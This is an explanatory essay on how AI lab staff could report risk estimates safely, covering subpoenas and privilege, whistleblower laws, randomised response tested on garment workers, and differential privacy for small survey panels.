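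If a custodian can link answers to names, a court can compel it to do so, even if it sincerely promised not to. Destroying the key helps only if the answers don't identify anyone by themselves, and Z's did. A custodian could obey a subpoena in full without exposing Dana if it held only percentages and untraceable tokens, but not if it also held her paragraph about the mixed-language test.

### Who could demand a lab's answers

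Lynch's reasoning depended heavily on the murder investigation. Researchers have a better chance of keeping interviews confidential in a civil lawsuit, where one private party wants another's records. In *Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998), Microsoft wanted two professors' interviews with employees of the browser company Netscape for its defence in an antitrust case, and the same appeals court let the professors withhold them. This is probably the closest precedent for an academic survey of AI lab staff, but it protects outside researchers, and a lab surveying its own employees would struggle to claim that protection. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, state laws that shield reporters' sources generally don't cover academics and don't apply in federal court.

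In US civil discovery, each side can demand documents, including private ones, if they are relevant to the dispute and proportionate to what is at stake. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept personal notes in 2017 about the company's future structure and Elon Musk's role in it. They became public in January 2026 as evidence in *Musk v. OpenAI*, Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. OpenAI objected that Musk's side had quoted them out of context. The notes were about control and money, but a note estimating a 20% chance of catastrophe would have had no special protection either.

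The same lawsuit exposed a 52-page memo that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent to independent board members in 2023. In it, he accused Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. He testified that he had used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. Musk's lawyers questioned him about the memo in a deposition, and the transcript became public.

Outside organisations that hold confidential records can be subpoenaed too, and the AI company may be the one seeking the records. In 2025 OpenAI used the Musk case to subpoena Nathan Calvin and the nonprofit he worked for as a lawyer, Encode, which had taken Musk's side on one issue in the case. The requests included documents about a California AI bill that Encode supported. Encode later helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, which has 267 unnamed signers. There is no sign that anyone has tried to obtain those names, but a court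 fight over them could cost more than a small nonprofit can afford.

Regulators can demand records without a lawsuit. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded records from OpenAI, including records of how it assessed risks before releasing a model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models for not supplying information it requests. US congressional committees can also issue subpoenas, and they don't consider themselves bound by attorney-client privilege.

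A company needs no court order for an internal investigation because it already owns the laptops and the messages. OpenAI reported that WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated Altman's brief removal as chief executive in 2023, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. If the company also holds the responses to a survey, only its own rules prevent investigators from reading them.

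### Privilege, certificates and deletion

A lab might ask its lawyers to run the survey. In the 1970s the general counsel of the drug company Upjohn sent managers a questionnaire about payments to foreign officials. The tax authorities demanded the answers, but in 1981 the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege covered them because the managers had responded so that the company could get legal advice.

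The privilege would protect Dana less than her employer because it belongs to the company, which can read her answer and later give it to a prosecutor without her consent. It covers what she told the lawyer but not the underlying facts, so an opposing lawyer could still ask her under oath what she saw in the mixed-language test. If the lab uses the survey to decide on a release, as Anthropic did, the survey also looks more like a business record than a request for legal advice. If the lab quotes the results in a system card, it may lose the privilege over more than the quoted sentence.

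A US certificate of confidentiality would protect Dana much better. It bars researchers from disclosing identifiable answers in any federal, state or local proceeding, whether civil, criminal, administrative or legislative, unless the participant consents. In *People v. Newman* (1973), New York's highest court relied on this kind of protection to let the director of a methadone programme withhold photographs of his patients from a murder investigation. The Belfast Project lost on similar facts because it had only a contract.

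Qualifying for a certificate of confidentiality is difficult because the research has to be related to health. The National Institutes of Health issue certificates automatically for the sensitive research they fund, and other researchers can apply. A university study of stress among AI safety staff might qualify, but a company's survey on whether to release a model almost certainly wouldn't. US law gives comparable protection to answers that federal statistical agencies collect under a pledge of confidentiality, so one of those agencies could in principle survey lab staff, though none seems to have done so.

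A company may destroy records on a regular schedule without anyone's permission until it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. It must then keep whatever might be relevant. If it deliberately destroys electronic evidence after that, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

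A court can also override a deletion promise made to outsiders. In May 2025 a judge in the copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to delete. The order stayed in force for about four months. An organiser who promises to erase signers' identities within 24 hours could receive a similar order before erasing them. It is safer not to collect the link to those identities or, failing that, to destroy it on a date announced before the survey opens and before any dispute is expected.

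### The case for writing nothing down

Suppose a survey finds that 40 of a lab's 100 researchers put the risk from a model above 10%. The lab releases the model, which later contributes to a disaster. The victims' lawyers would show the jury that figure before almost anything else. If the lab had never asked, they would have to find the 40 researchers and question them one at a time. A cautious company lawyer could therefore advise against asking, or prefer a question too vague to produce a damaging answer. Anthropic's box for everything under 50% would have served that purpose, although there is no evidence that Anthropic chose it for that reason.

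But nobody can act on or audit a warning that was never written down. The board never sees it, and the engineer who could fix the safeguard may not hear about it. METR could find the faults in Anthropic's survey only because there was a written form and a record of how many people had ticked each box.

Silence also protects a company less in court than it seems to. Witnesses can testify about conversations, as Sutskever did about a memo he hoped would disappear. A jury may take a company's failure to ask its own experts as a sign that it didn't want to know, while a written warning may help the company if it also recorded what it did in response. On balance, labs should record the estimates without names and document their response in detail. Their lawyers may still disagree, because the company bears the legal risk of a candid document while the public gets most of the benefit.

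### Reporting a danger and stating a probability

Whistleblower law forbids retaliation only against people who report certain matters to certain recipients, and a person who gives a probability in a survey may be doing neither. A whistleblower who sues over retaliation also usually has to show that the employer knew who made the report, whereas confidentiality is meant to stop the employer from learning who gave an answer.

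California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but only if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They also need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

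Dana works on biological misuse, so she is probably covered. If she tells her manager that a safeguard fails on mixed-language requests about pathogens, she has a good claim to protection. If she says in a university survey that she puts the risk at 30%, she has almost none, because the university isn't on the list and a bare number isn't specific. An engineer on a product team might have no protection under the act in either case. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The act leaves it to the company to ensure anonymity.

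In the European Union, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff, and in some circumstances those who go to the press. But the report must still concern a breach, or a reasonable suspicion that one has happened or very probably will. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a researcher could argue that a neglected danger is a breach. The directive also forbids whoever receives a report from revealing the reporter's identity without consent, except where the law requires it for an investigation or court case. The college's contract with Moloney included the same exception, which was missing from the form his interviewees signed.

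The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security even if no one had broken a law. Bullock and Arnold think it probably would not cover fears of highly speculative future harms, or disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. The bill would also make contractual waivers of its protections unenforceable, which would weaken agreements like those OpenAI once pressed departing staff to sign. It does not appear to have become law as of early December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January. None of these laws gives AI researchers anything like the limited immunity that US pilots can get by reporting their own mistakes.

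Famous cases offer little evidence of how much anonymity helps people who do report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Only four had sought anonymity. All four got it, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner later lost it.

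Anonymity failed in two of the four cases, but the sample probably overstates how often it fails and understates how many people want it, because people whose anonymity holds are less likely to become famous. Beri and Baker acknowledge the second bias and suspect that distress leads some whistleblowers to neglect to protect themselves. Others may go public on purpose, because an employer who punishes a well-known critic is easier to catch.

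Manning lost anonymity after confiding in someone online who told the authorities. Winner had printed a classified report at work, and investigators found that only six people had printed it and that, of those six, only she had emailed the news site that received it. Neither lost anonymity because a custodian obeyed a subpoena. A lab could check its own access records as investigators did in Winner's case. Beri and Baker recommend letting AI whistleblowers submit tips through a lawyer or an anonymous online platform. A lawyer could also tell the whistleblower which details to leave out before anyone with access to the lab's records reads the tip.

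## Randomised response tested on garment workers in Bangladesh

Deniability would help Dana even if a manager or a court got hold of her answer. The two coin flips at the start gave her that deniability through a simple form of randomised response, in which chance alters some answers and the organiser knows the odds. Nobody appears to have tried this method on AI researchers. The best evidence from inside a company comes from asking garment workers about harassment by their supervisors.

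### Two answers in every ten

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, surveyed workers at two factories of a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer that employs more than 25,000 people. They interviewed the workers by phone, outside working hours. The fieldwork ran from September to November 2021, according to the trial's registry entry, *Survey Design for Sensitive Information in Organizations*. The team interviewed 2,245 of the 3,578 workers it tried to recruit, and could not reach most of the others by phone. It dropped 102 interviews, nearly all by one interviewer who had not followed the procedure for entering answers. Of the remaining 2,143 workers, 81% were women, and the average worker had less than seven years of schooling.

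Interviewers asked each worker whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For each of the three, the interviewer read out a list of actions, and the worker said "yes" if any had happened, without saying which.

The researchers randomly assigned workers to different versions of the survey. Some got a direct question, and others got hard garbling, in which the survey system automatically records a known share of "no" answers as "yes" and never changes a "yes". Here the system set two in every ten answers to "yes" in advance, whatever the worker was going to say. Interviewers explained this and told workers that if they said yes, "you won't be the only one saying YES".

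The team also tried two other ways to win workers' trust. In some interviews, the interviewer first chatted with the worker about family and hobbies. In others, she left out questions about the worker's supervisor and production team, which could have helped someone trace a leaked answer back to the worker. The table gives the effect of each change in percentage points, with a 95% range calculated from the published standard errors.

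| | Threats | Physical harassment | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate with a direct question and no other change | 9.9% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Effect of hard garbling | +4.5 (1.5 to 7.4) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.8) | +4.8 (2.5 to 7.0) |
| Effect of friendly conversation | +1.1 (−2.8 to 5.1) | −0.9 (−4.9 to 3.0) | +1.9 (−1.7 to 5.5) |
| Effect of leaving out team and supervisor | +1.0 (−3.8 to 5.8) | +2.8 (−0.8 to 6.4) | +0.5 (−3.5 to 4.4) |

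Boudreau and colleagues express the effects of garbling as increases of 45%, 290% and 271%. The last two figures are fragile because so few people admitted harassment when asked directly. In the baseline group, 1.5% is about six people. If we combine all the groups that got a direct question, the rate of reported physical harassment rises from 1.9% without garbling to 5.7% with it, so it triples rather than nearly quadrupling. But the ranges for garbling all exclude zero, which is not true of either of the other changes.

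Conversation and leaving out the team may help when combined with garbling. For threats, using all three together raised reporting by more than their separate effects added up, though the data were inconclusive for physical and sexual harassment. This would make sense, because garbling reassures only workers who believe their answers are really garbled. Conversation may have made men less willing to report, since they were all talking to a woman they didn't know.

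Garbled answers can also reveal how complaints are distributed across teams. The researchers estimated that 40% of the 112 production teams had at least one member who reported sexual harassment, but that only 8% of those teams had more than one. A company that waits for two complaints about the same supervisor would miss most cases. A lab could use the same calculation to find out whether its worried staff are in one team or spread across many, but it would have to ask people which team they were in, which would make them easier to identify.

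### Did workers trust the noise or the reassurance?

Nobody could check who had suffered harassment, so the researchers had to assume that higher figures were more accurate. To rule out alternatives, they tested whether workers had understood the explanation they were given, and 8.8% got at least one of two questions wrong. Even when the researchers counted all of those workers as having said "no", garbling raised reporting by 3.6 to 3.8 points for each type of harassment.

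Some workers might also have used garbling to falsely accuse a supervisor and take his job. If many had done so, the effect of garbling should have been larger among workers with at least eight years of schooling, the informal requirement for promotion. The researchers found no consistent difference.

It is harder to dismiss the possibility that the script, rather than the garbling, produced the difference. Interviewers promised all workers confidentiality in general terms, but told only those in the garbled version that the system made it "safe to report an issue". After the three garbled questions, interviewers directly asked all workers whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Workers from the garbled version were no more likely than the others to say yes. This suggests that the script hadn't simply made them more trusting, though they may have had less to fear from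 that question.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025) planned a follow-up trial, described in *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, that would survey 5,377 workers with more closely matched assurances. A third would get a direct question, a third would have 20% of answers garbled, and a third would have only 1% garbled. Interviewers would also ask whether an accident at the factory had killed anyone. The researchers can check those answers against newspaper reports to find out whether garbling leads people to report things that didn't happen. They say they have already replicated the main effect in a community survey and a pilot. Boudreau's (2026) registry entry for the trial lists no results.

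The 1% group matters most for anyone hoping to copy the method. If 5.7% of workers report physical harassment, only about 23% of the recorded "yes" answers are genuine complaints with 20% garbling, compared with 86% with 1% garbling. If workers speak up just as readily under 1%, the company gets cleaner data by offering them a protection that barely exists. The researchers suggest, more charitably, that someone who sees a leaked file may know that answers were garbled without knowing how often.

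### Why false complaints protect real ones

The idea comes from *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2018), which models a head office, a manager who may be misbehaving, and an employee who knows whether the manager is. Head office wants to act on the employee's reports, but the manager can threaten to punish the employee if it does.

If head office investigates only after a complaint, the manager can make that threat with almost no burden to himself, because the employee stays silent, no investigation follows, and he never has to carry it out. If head office also investigates some managers about whom nobody has complained, he can't tell from an investigation whether she talked. He would have to punish some employees who kept quiet, so silence would protect them less.

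Boudreau and colleagues turn this into a condition for when a respondent will speak. Give Dana a personal benefit *B* from telling the truth and a further benefit *S* if her answer does some good. If her answer leaks, she pays a cost *C* that grows with her manager's confidence that she really said yes. With a share *g* of "no" answers garbled, and assuming that she expects a leak, she says yes if

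*B* + (1 − *g*)(*S* − *C*) ≥ 0.

Suppose *B* and *S* are both 1, and *C* is 3 if Dana's manager is certain. Without garbling, the sum is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so Dana says no. Now suppose *g* is 0.2 and 30% of her colleagues mean yes. A recorded "yes" is then genuine with probability 0.68. If *C* falls in proportion, to about 2.05, the sum is 1 + 0.8 × (1 − 2.05) = 0.16, so Dana says yes. The garbling helps her because her manager is less sure about a "yes", and because a "no" would still have a one-in-five chance of being recorded as a "yes".

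The same reasoning applies to what a company does with the answers. If a lab re-tests a safeguard the week after Dana complains about it, the re-test can reveal her complaint even if nobody sees the survey. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) therefore concerns randomised audits, which an organisation sometimes carries out when there has been no report. If the lab also re-tested one in five of the safeguards nobody had complained about, it would be somewhat harder to infer that Dana had complained. The response has to be mild enough to be fair when there was no complaint. Boudreau and colleagues think sending a manager to a training seminar would be acceptable on such evidence, but firing him would not.

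### Warner's spinner and the two formulas

*Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) first proposed the method, using a spinner that points to "A" with probability *p* and to "B" otherwise. Each respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to the group they belong to. This is equivalent to answering "Are you in A?" with probability *p* and "Are you in B?" with probability 1 − *p*, without the interviewer learning which question was answered.

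Let *t* be the true share of people in group A and *y* the share who say yes. Members of A say yes with probability *p*, and everyone else with probability 1 − *p*, so

*y* = *tp* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*).

Rearranging gives the estimate:

*t* = (*y* − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1).

If *p* is 1, this is a direct question. If *p* is ½, the answers contain no information, and the formula divides by zero. Dana's two coin flips are equivalent to a spinner with *p* = 0.75.

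With hard garbling, everyone who means yes gets a recorded "yes", and so does a share *g* of the rest. So *y* = *t* + (1 − *t*)*g*, and

*t* = (*y* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

Suppose an organiser samples 30 researchers from a population in which 30% put the risk from a model above 10%, and everyone follows the procedure. With a spinner set to *p* = 0.75, the expected number of "yes" answers is 12, or 40%, and the formula gives (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 30%. With garbling at *g* = 0.2, the expected number is 13.2, or 44%, and the formula gives (0.44 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 30%.

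Both methods are right on average, but the estimate from any single survey can be far off. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error, is √(*y*(1 − *y*)/*n*) for a direct question asked of *n* people. The corrections increase it because they divide by 2*p* − 1 or 1 − *g*. With 30 people, the standard error is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 30) / 0.5, or 18 percentage points, for the spinner and √(0.44 × 0.56 / 30) / 0.8, or 11 points, for garbling.

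| Method | Standard error with 30 people | People needed to match 30 direct answers | Chance that a recorded "yes" is true | Chance that a recorded "no" hides a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, answered honestly | 8 points | 30 | 100% | 0% |
| Warner's spinner, *p* = 0.75 | 18 points | 137 | 56% | 12.5% |
| Garbling, *g* = 0.2, each answer drawn separately | 11 points | 55 | 68% | 0% |
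| Garbling, *g* = 0.2, exactly six answers set to "yes" | 9 points | about 38 | 68% | 0% |

The figure of 137 comes from setting the spinner's variance, 0.96/*n*, equal to 0.007, the variance from 30 direct answers. A lab with only 30 suitable researchers would be 107 short of the number the spinner requires to match that precision.

The team in Bangladesh used, or tried to use, the method in the last row. If the software draws separately for each answer, it might garble three or ten of the thirty, and the organiser doesn't know how many. Fixing the number at six removes most of that uncertainty, though the organiser still doesn't know how many of the six would have said yes anyway. *Garbling*, from Safely Report, survey software built for this purpose, gives another reason to fix the number: with few respondents, separate draws may not garble anyone's answer. In a ten-person team with *g*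 = 0.2, that would happen 11% of the time.

If the file leaks, setting a fixed number of answers to "yes" reveals more than drawing separately for each answer. A manager who knows that the software set exactly two of his team's ten answers to "yes", and who sees three, can be sure that at least one person complained. With separate draws he could never be certain, because the software might have set all three.

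Warner argued that the noise was worth accepting because people lie when asked directly, and interviewing more of them doesn't correct the lie. If some of the worried researchers among the same thirty hide their view when asked directly, the organiser's estimate is too low on average, and it also varies by chance. Counting both errors, and assuming that noise makes everyone honest, garbling with separate draws is more accurate than a direct question when more than about 28% of the worried researchers would hide their view. For the spinner, the threshold is 56%.

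### Innocent people who won't say yes

Adding random noise to answers often fails to make people honest. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments in which randomised response could give lower or less accurate estimates than direct questions, and sometimes negative estimates, which are impossible.

Randomised response can easily produce a negative estimate, even when everyone with something to admit tells the truth. In a common version of the method, respondents who roll certain numbers on a die must say yes whatever the truth is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have done something embarrassing and all of them admit it. A quarter of the other 900, or 225 people, roll a number that requires a yes, but 90 of them can't bring themselves to say it. The organiser counts 235 "yes" answers where chance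 alone should have produced 250, and the formula gives −2%.

John and colleagues found that respondents did fear others would take an innocent answer for an admission. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was desirable, or when the researchers merely described it as desirable, and it shrank when a small design change eased the fear. A lab's staff might therefore disobey the coin where worrying about risk looks disloyal, which is where the lab most needs the technique, even if they would follow it where colleagues admire people who worry.

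Respondents also disobey the instructions to protect themselves. If Dana's coin tells her to write "yes" and she is afraid of a "yes", she can write "no" and nobody will know. Once all the nervous people do this, the only "yes" answers left come from people who mean them, so a "yes" is no longer deniable. According to Boudreau and colleagues, Chuang and others found in 2020 that respondents often ignored the instructions in this way.

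*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) argues that randomised response should do no better than a direct question in a workplace. In the paper's laboratory experiments, it did better than predicted, and hard garbling beat direct questions, as expected. However, participants behaved more as the theory predicts when they could learn from others' experience. Randomised response with coins might therefore work in an AI lab's first survey but stop working by the fifth, once people have heard how their colleagues answered. False accusations also caused a small but persistent bias in the experiments.

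Hard garbling avoids the disobedience because respondents never have to say anything untrue. But people who answer "no" must accept a one-in-five chance that the file will show a "yes" beside their name. The garment workers didn't seem to mind. None broke off the interview because of it, and they were as likely as the others to take part in a second survey two weeks later. Some AI researchers might object more strongly, especially those who think talk of catastrophe is foolish and would hate to have it attributed to them.

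### The crosswise model and list experiments

Survey researchers have tried other designs to stop respondents disobeying the instructions. In the crosswise model, the respondent sees two statements, such as "I put the risk above 10%" and "My mother's birthday is in January, February or March", and says only whether her answers to them would be the same or different. The organiser knows that about a quarter of mothers have such birthdays, so the arithmetic is the same as Warner's, without a spinner. Walzenbach and Hinz (2019), who re-examine the method in *Pouring water into wine*, explain that its appeal is that it gives respondents no obviously safe answer.

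Höglinger and Jann tested randomised response by asking people whether they had cheated in dice games. Their online study had 6,505 participants, and they could compare each person's answer with what that person had done. The crosswise model got more cheats to confess, but it also labelled a substantial number of honest people as cheats. Two older forms of randomised response did not reduce misreporting, and none of the methods outperformed a direct question.

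Careless answers alone can produce such false positives. Suppose nobody is worried, and a fifth of respondents tick "same" or "different" at random. The rest answer "same" three times in four, so 70% of all answers are "same" instead of 75%, and the formula gives an estimate of 10% worried. An organiser who expected people to hide their worries would probably take that 10% as proof that the method worked.

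List experiments avoid the puzzle about birthdays. Half of the respondents get, say, four harmless statements and report how many are true of them, without saying which. The other half get the same four plus the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement. But the harmless statements add a lot of noise. With thirty researchers in two groups of fifteen, and harmless counts that typically vary by about one, the standard error would be around 38 percentage points. Boudreau and colleagues add that managers could tell staff always to give the smallest plausible number.

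The best evidence for these techniques comes from a 2011 Mississippi referendum on an anti-abortion measure. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) asked people in the state how they had voted, using direct questions and several indirect methods, and compared the answers with the official count. Direct questions understated the vote against the measure. The indirect methods came closer, and randomised response was among the least biased.

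That result is encouraging because a real vote on abortion is more like an opinion about AI risk than a dice game is. But an official count can be used to check only the survey's total. If 30 of 100 people voted no, but ten of them denied it and ten others falsely claimed they had, the survey would still report 30%, matching the official count. Höglinger and Jann could detect both kinds of error because they knew what each individual had done. The voters were also answering a one-off survey by strangers, so they had no reason to work out how their colleagues would respond or how a manager would interpret a "yes".

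### What would change at an AI lab

AI researchers would understand the mathematics, which should reduce errors from confusion, but they would also see how little protection they were getting. If 30% of staff are worried, a recorded "yes" is genuine 68% of the time. If Dana's manager already thought it 60% likely that she was worried, a "yes" raises that to 88%. To lower the 68% to 50%, the organiser would have to garble 43% of the "no" answers, and with thirty people and a separate draw for each, the standard error would rise to 16 points.

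The garment workers were much better protected because few of them reported harassment. Hard garbling therefore suits questions to which few people would say yes, such as "In the past six months, has a manager asked you to soften a risk assessment?" If the true rate is 5%, only 21% of the recorded "yes" answers are genuine. A survey of thirty people would be useless because the standard error would be 10 percentage points. With 1,000 respondents it would be 1.7 points, and below one point if the software garbled a fixed number of answers. A large lab could already run that survey, and the question is similar enough to those asked in Bangladesh that the result there is a reasonable guide.

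Garbling would have worked badly for Anthropic's question about whether Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher. If all sixteen respondents had answered "no" and software had changed each "no" to "yes" with probability 0.2, it would have recorded about three "yes" answers on average, and five or more about a fifth of the time. The organisers also couldn't have asked the five recorded as answering "yes" what they meant, since some of them might have said "no". Boudreau and colleagues asked workers who reported harassment under the direct question whether they had told anyone at the factory, but for the same reason they couldn't ask this in the garbled version.

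Hard garbling protects only "yes" answers. Every recorded "no" is genuine, so a sceptic who answers "no" at a company whose leaders talk constantly about catastrophe has no deniability. Warner's method protects both answers but loses much more accuracy. An organiser could also garble in both directions, but would lose accuracy for the same reason.

Repeating the survey weakens the protection. If the software makes fresh draws each quarter and someone can link the files, three recorded "yes" answers in a row mean there is a 98% chance that Dana's true answer is "yes". The organiser could make one draw per person and reuse it for as long as the question stays the same, but this would create a list of whose answers the software is changing, and anyone who obtained it could remove the noise. The system in Bangladesh had a similar weakness because it used encrypted codes assigned in advance. Its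 interviewers also heard the true answers, so workers could plausibly deny their recorded answers to anyone who saw the file but had to trust the interviewer to keep their true answers confidential.

There is little evidence on whether lab staff would trust such a system. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) reports a survey of 796 people working in AI, of whom only 39, about 5%, declined to name their employer. The survey team took this as a sign that respondents trusted its promise of anonymity. But people who distrusted the promise could have skipped the survey, and some employees of small companies wrote "startup" instead of a name. The survey also asked about working conditions rather than whether an employer's next product might kill people.

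The biggest difference is that labs want probabilities, while the hard garbling used with the garment workers handles only yes-or-no questions. Warner suggested handling several categories, such as five income classes, by asking for a separate randomised answer about each. An organiser could do the same with five bands of risk. But with thirty researchers and *p* = 0.75, the estimate for a band that contains 20% of them would have a standard error of 17 percentage points, so the organiser could hardly tell an alarmed group from a calm one.

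Five answers also reveal more about Dana than one. If her manager initially considers each band equally likely, a single "yes" to the top band raises his estimate that she belongs there from 20% to 43%. If he also sees "no" for the other four, it rises to 69%. The organiser could add more noise, but with only thirty people the results would be too inaccurate. Alternatively, a custodian who sees the true probabilities could average them and add noise only to the average. This distorts the result far less, but Dana would have to trust the custodian with her real number.

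## Publishing results from a panel of thirty: differential privacy worked through

A custodian who holds everyone's true answer can add noise once, to the published total, instead of having each of the thirty people alter their own answer. Differential privacy is the theory of how much noise is needed to protect each person's answer. No AI lab is known to have published staff opinions this way, so this example is invented. A lab has 30 safety researchers, including Dana. Every quarter, an outside custodian asks all of them whether a planned release is too risky and publishes how many said yes.

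In the first quarter, 12 of 30 say yes. Priya then leaves the company, as everyone on the team knows, and the next report shows 11 of 29. Unless someone else has changed their mind, Priya must have been one of the twelve. Switching to percentages wouldn't hide this, because 11 is the only count out of 29 that rounds to 38%.

### Minimum group sizes and subtraction

Staff surveys often protect respondents by withholding results for groups below a minimum size. According to Microsoft's *Manage Viva Glint confidentiality thresholds*, the default minimums in its staff-survey software are five people for rated questions and ten for comments. The UK civil service's 2021 survey reported no results for groups smaller than ten.

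Microsoft says it chose a minimum group size of five because averages can reveal individual answers. If two people's scores average three, anyone who knows that one of them gave a five also knows that the other gave a one. The software publishes three figures for each group, which readers could combine, so Microsoft requires one person for each figure and adds two for uncertainty. Like *k*-anonymity, this rule of thumb fails when everyone in a group gives the same answer.

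Readers can also recover a hidden group's result by subtraction. Suppose the panel consists of teams of 14, 12 and 4, and the custodian hides the result for the team of four but reports that 12 of the 30 are worried, including 5 of the 14 and 3 of the 12. The other four worried people must be the whole hidden team. The Welsh Government's *Glossary of main terms* states that hidden groups' answers still counted towards the totals in the civil service survey, so the same calculation was possible in principle.

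Survey software can guard against this by also hiding the next smallest group, so that readers learn only that 7 of the remaining 16 are worried. But by default, both Viva Glint and a rival, Culture Amp, seem to do this only when the hidden group is a single person, so the team of four would stay exposed unless someone chose a stricter setting.

No setting of this kind would have protected Priya, because the two reports cover 30 and 29 people, both far above any minimum, and neither contains a small group to hide. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, call this kind of comparison a differencing attack. In their example, someone asks how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it.

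The custodian could watch for such pairs and withhold the second report, but Dwork and Roth point out that refusing to answer can itself reveal the answer. If the custodian withholds a report only when a departure has lowered the number of worried people, everyone can infer from the missing report that Priya was worried. Withholding a report after every departure would reveal nothing, but in a growing industry the custodian might then rarely publish one.

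### The definition

In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006) limited how much any one person's answer could affect the chance of any given report, instead of looking for dangerous combinations of reports.

Let *D* and *D′* be two possible sets of answers from the panel that differ in one person's answer. Let *M* be the procedure, including any random noise, that turns the answers into a published result. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

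P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*).

The custodian chooses the value of ε. If ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, then e^ε is 3. The probability of any published result given Dana's actual answer is then between one third and three times what it would have been given the opposite answer.

This limits what Dana's manager can learn, even if he already knows how the other 29 answered. If he initially thought there was a 50% chance that she was worried, the report can raise his estimate to at most 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. If he started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, it can raise his estimate to at most 25%. The two coin flips described at the beginning gave Dana the same protection, because they made a "yes" three times as likely if she was worried.

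An exact count does not satisfy the definition for any ε. If 11 of the others are worried, the reported count is always 12 when Dana is worried and never 12 when she isn't, so the ratio between the two probabilities is infinite. The hard garbling used with garment workers also fails when the definition is applied to each recorded answer, because every recorded "no" is genuine.

Kao and Reiter (2025), in *Interval Estimation for Binomial Proportions Under Differential Privacy*, note that researchers recommend an ε of about one or less, though organisations often use larger values for accuracy. A factor of 3 is therefore roughly the weakest protection those researchers would endorse.

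### One noisy number

Changing Dana's answer changes the number of worried people by at most one. Dwork and colleagues call this maximum change the sensitivity of the count, and they match the noise to it. The custodian draws a random number *y* from the Laplace distribution, whose density is

*h*(*y*) = (ε/2) × e^(−ε|*y*|),

and publishes the true count plus *y*. The density is highest at zero and falls off equally on both sides. With ε = ln 3 it falls by a factor of 3 for each person's distance from the true count.

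Suppose the custodian publishes 13. The noise was 1 if the true count is 12 and 2 if it is 11, and noise of 2 is a third as likely as noise of 1. The distances from any published number to 11 and to 12 differ by at most one, so no published number can be more than three times as likely under one count as under the other.

The variance of this noise is 2/ε², which is 1.66 when ε is ln 3, so its standard deviation is 1.29 people, or 4.3 percentage points on a panel of 30. (The 2006 paper gives the standard deviation as 1/ε, but it is √2/ε.) The probability that the size of the noise exceeds *t* people is e^(−ε*t*), which is 5% when *t* is ln 20/ε, or 2.73 people. The published share is therefore within about 9 points of the true share 95% of the time. A true share of 40% would usually be published as a figure between 31% and 49%, which is accurate enough to distinguish a divided panel from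 a calm one.

The noise also makes the subtraction that exposed Priya unreliable. The difference between two noisy counts has a standard deviation of 1.8 people, and her answer changes it by only one. But the custodian has to draw new noise for each report. If the custodian added the same 0.7 to both counts to keep the trend accurate, the published counts would be 12.7 and 11.7, and the difference would again be exactly one.

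The amount of noise doesn't depend on the size of the group, so it distorts percentages more for small groups. For a team of six, 2.73 people is 45 percentage points. If three of the six were worried, the custodian might report anything from 5% to 95%. Publishing figures for five such teams gives each person the same privacy guarantee as publishing one, because each person belongs to only one team, but all five figures would be useless. Adding them up would also give a noisier total, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points instead of 4.3.

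Government agencies have the same problem with small districts. *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026) shows that one popular method for estimating local poverty or smoking rates gives some measurable privacy protection without added noise, if the agency releases random draws from its model instead of fixed estimates. Five teams are probably too few to fit such a model.

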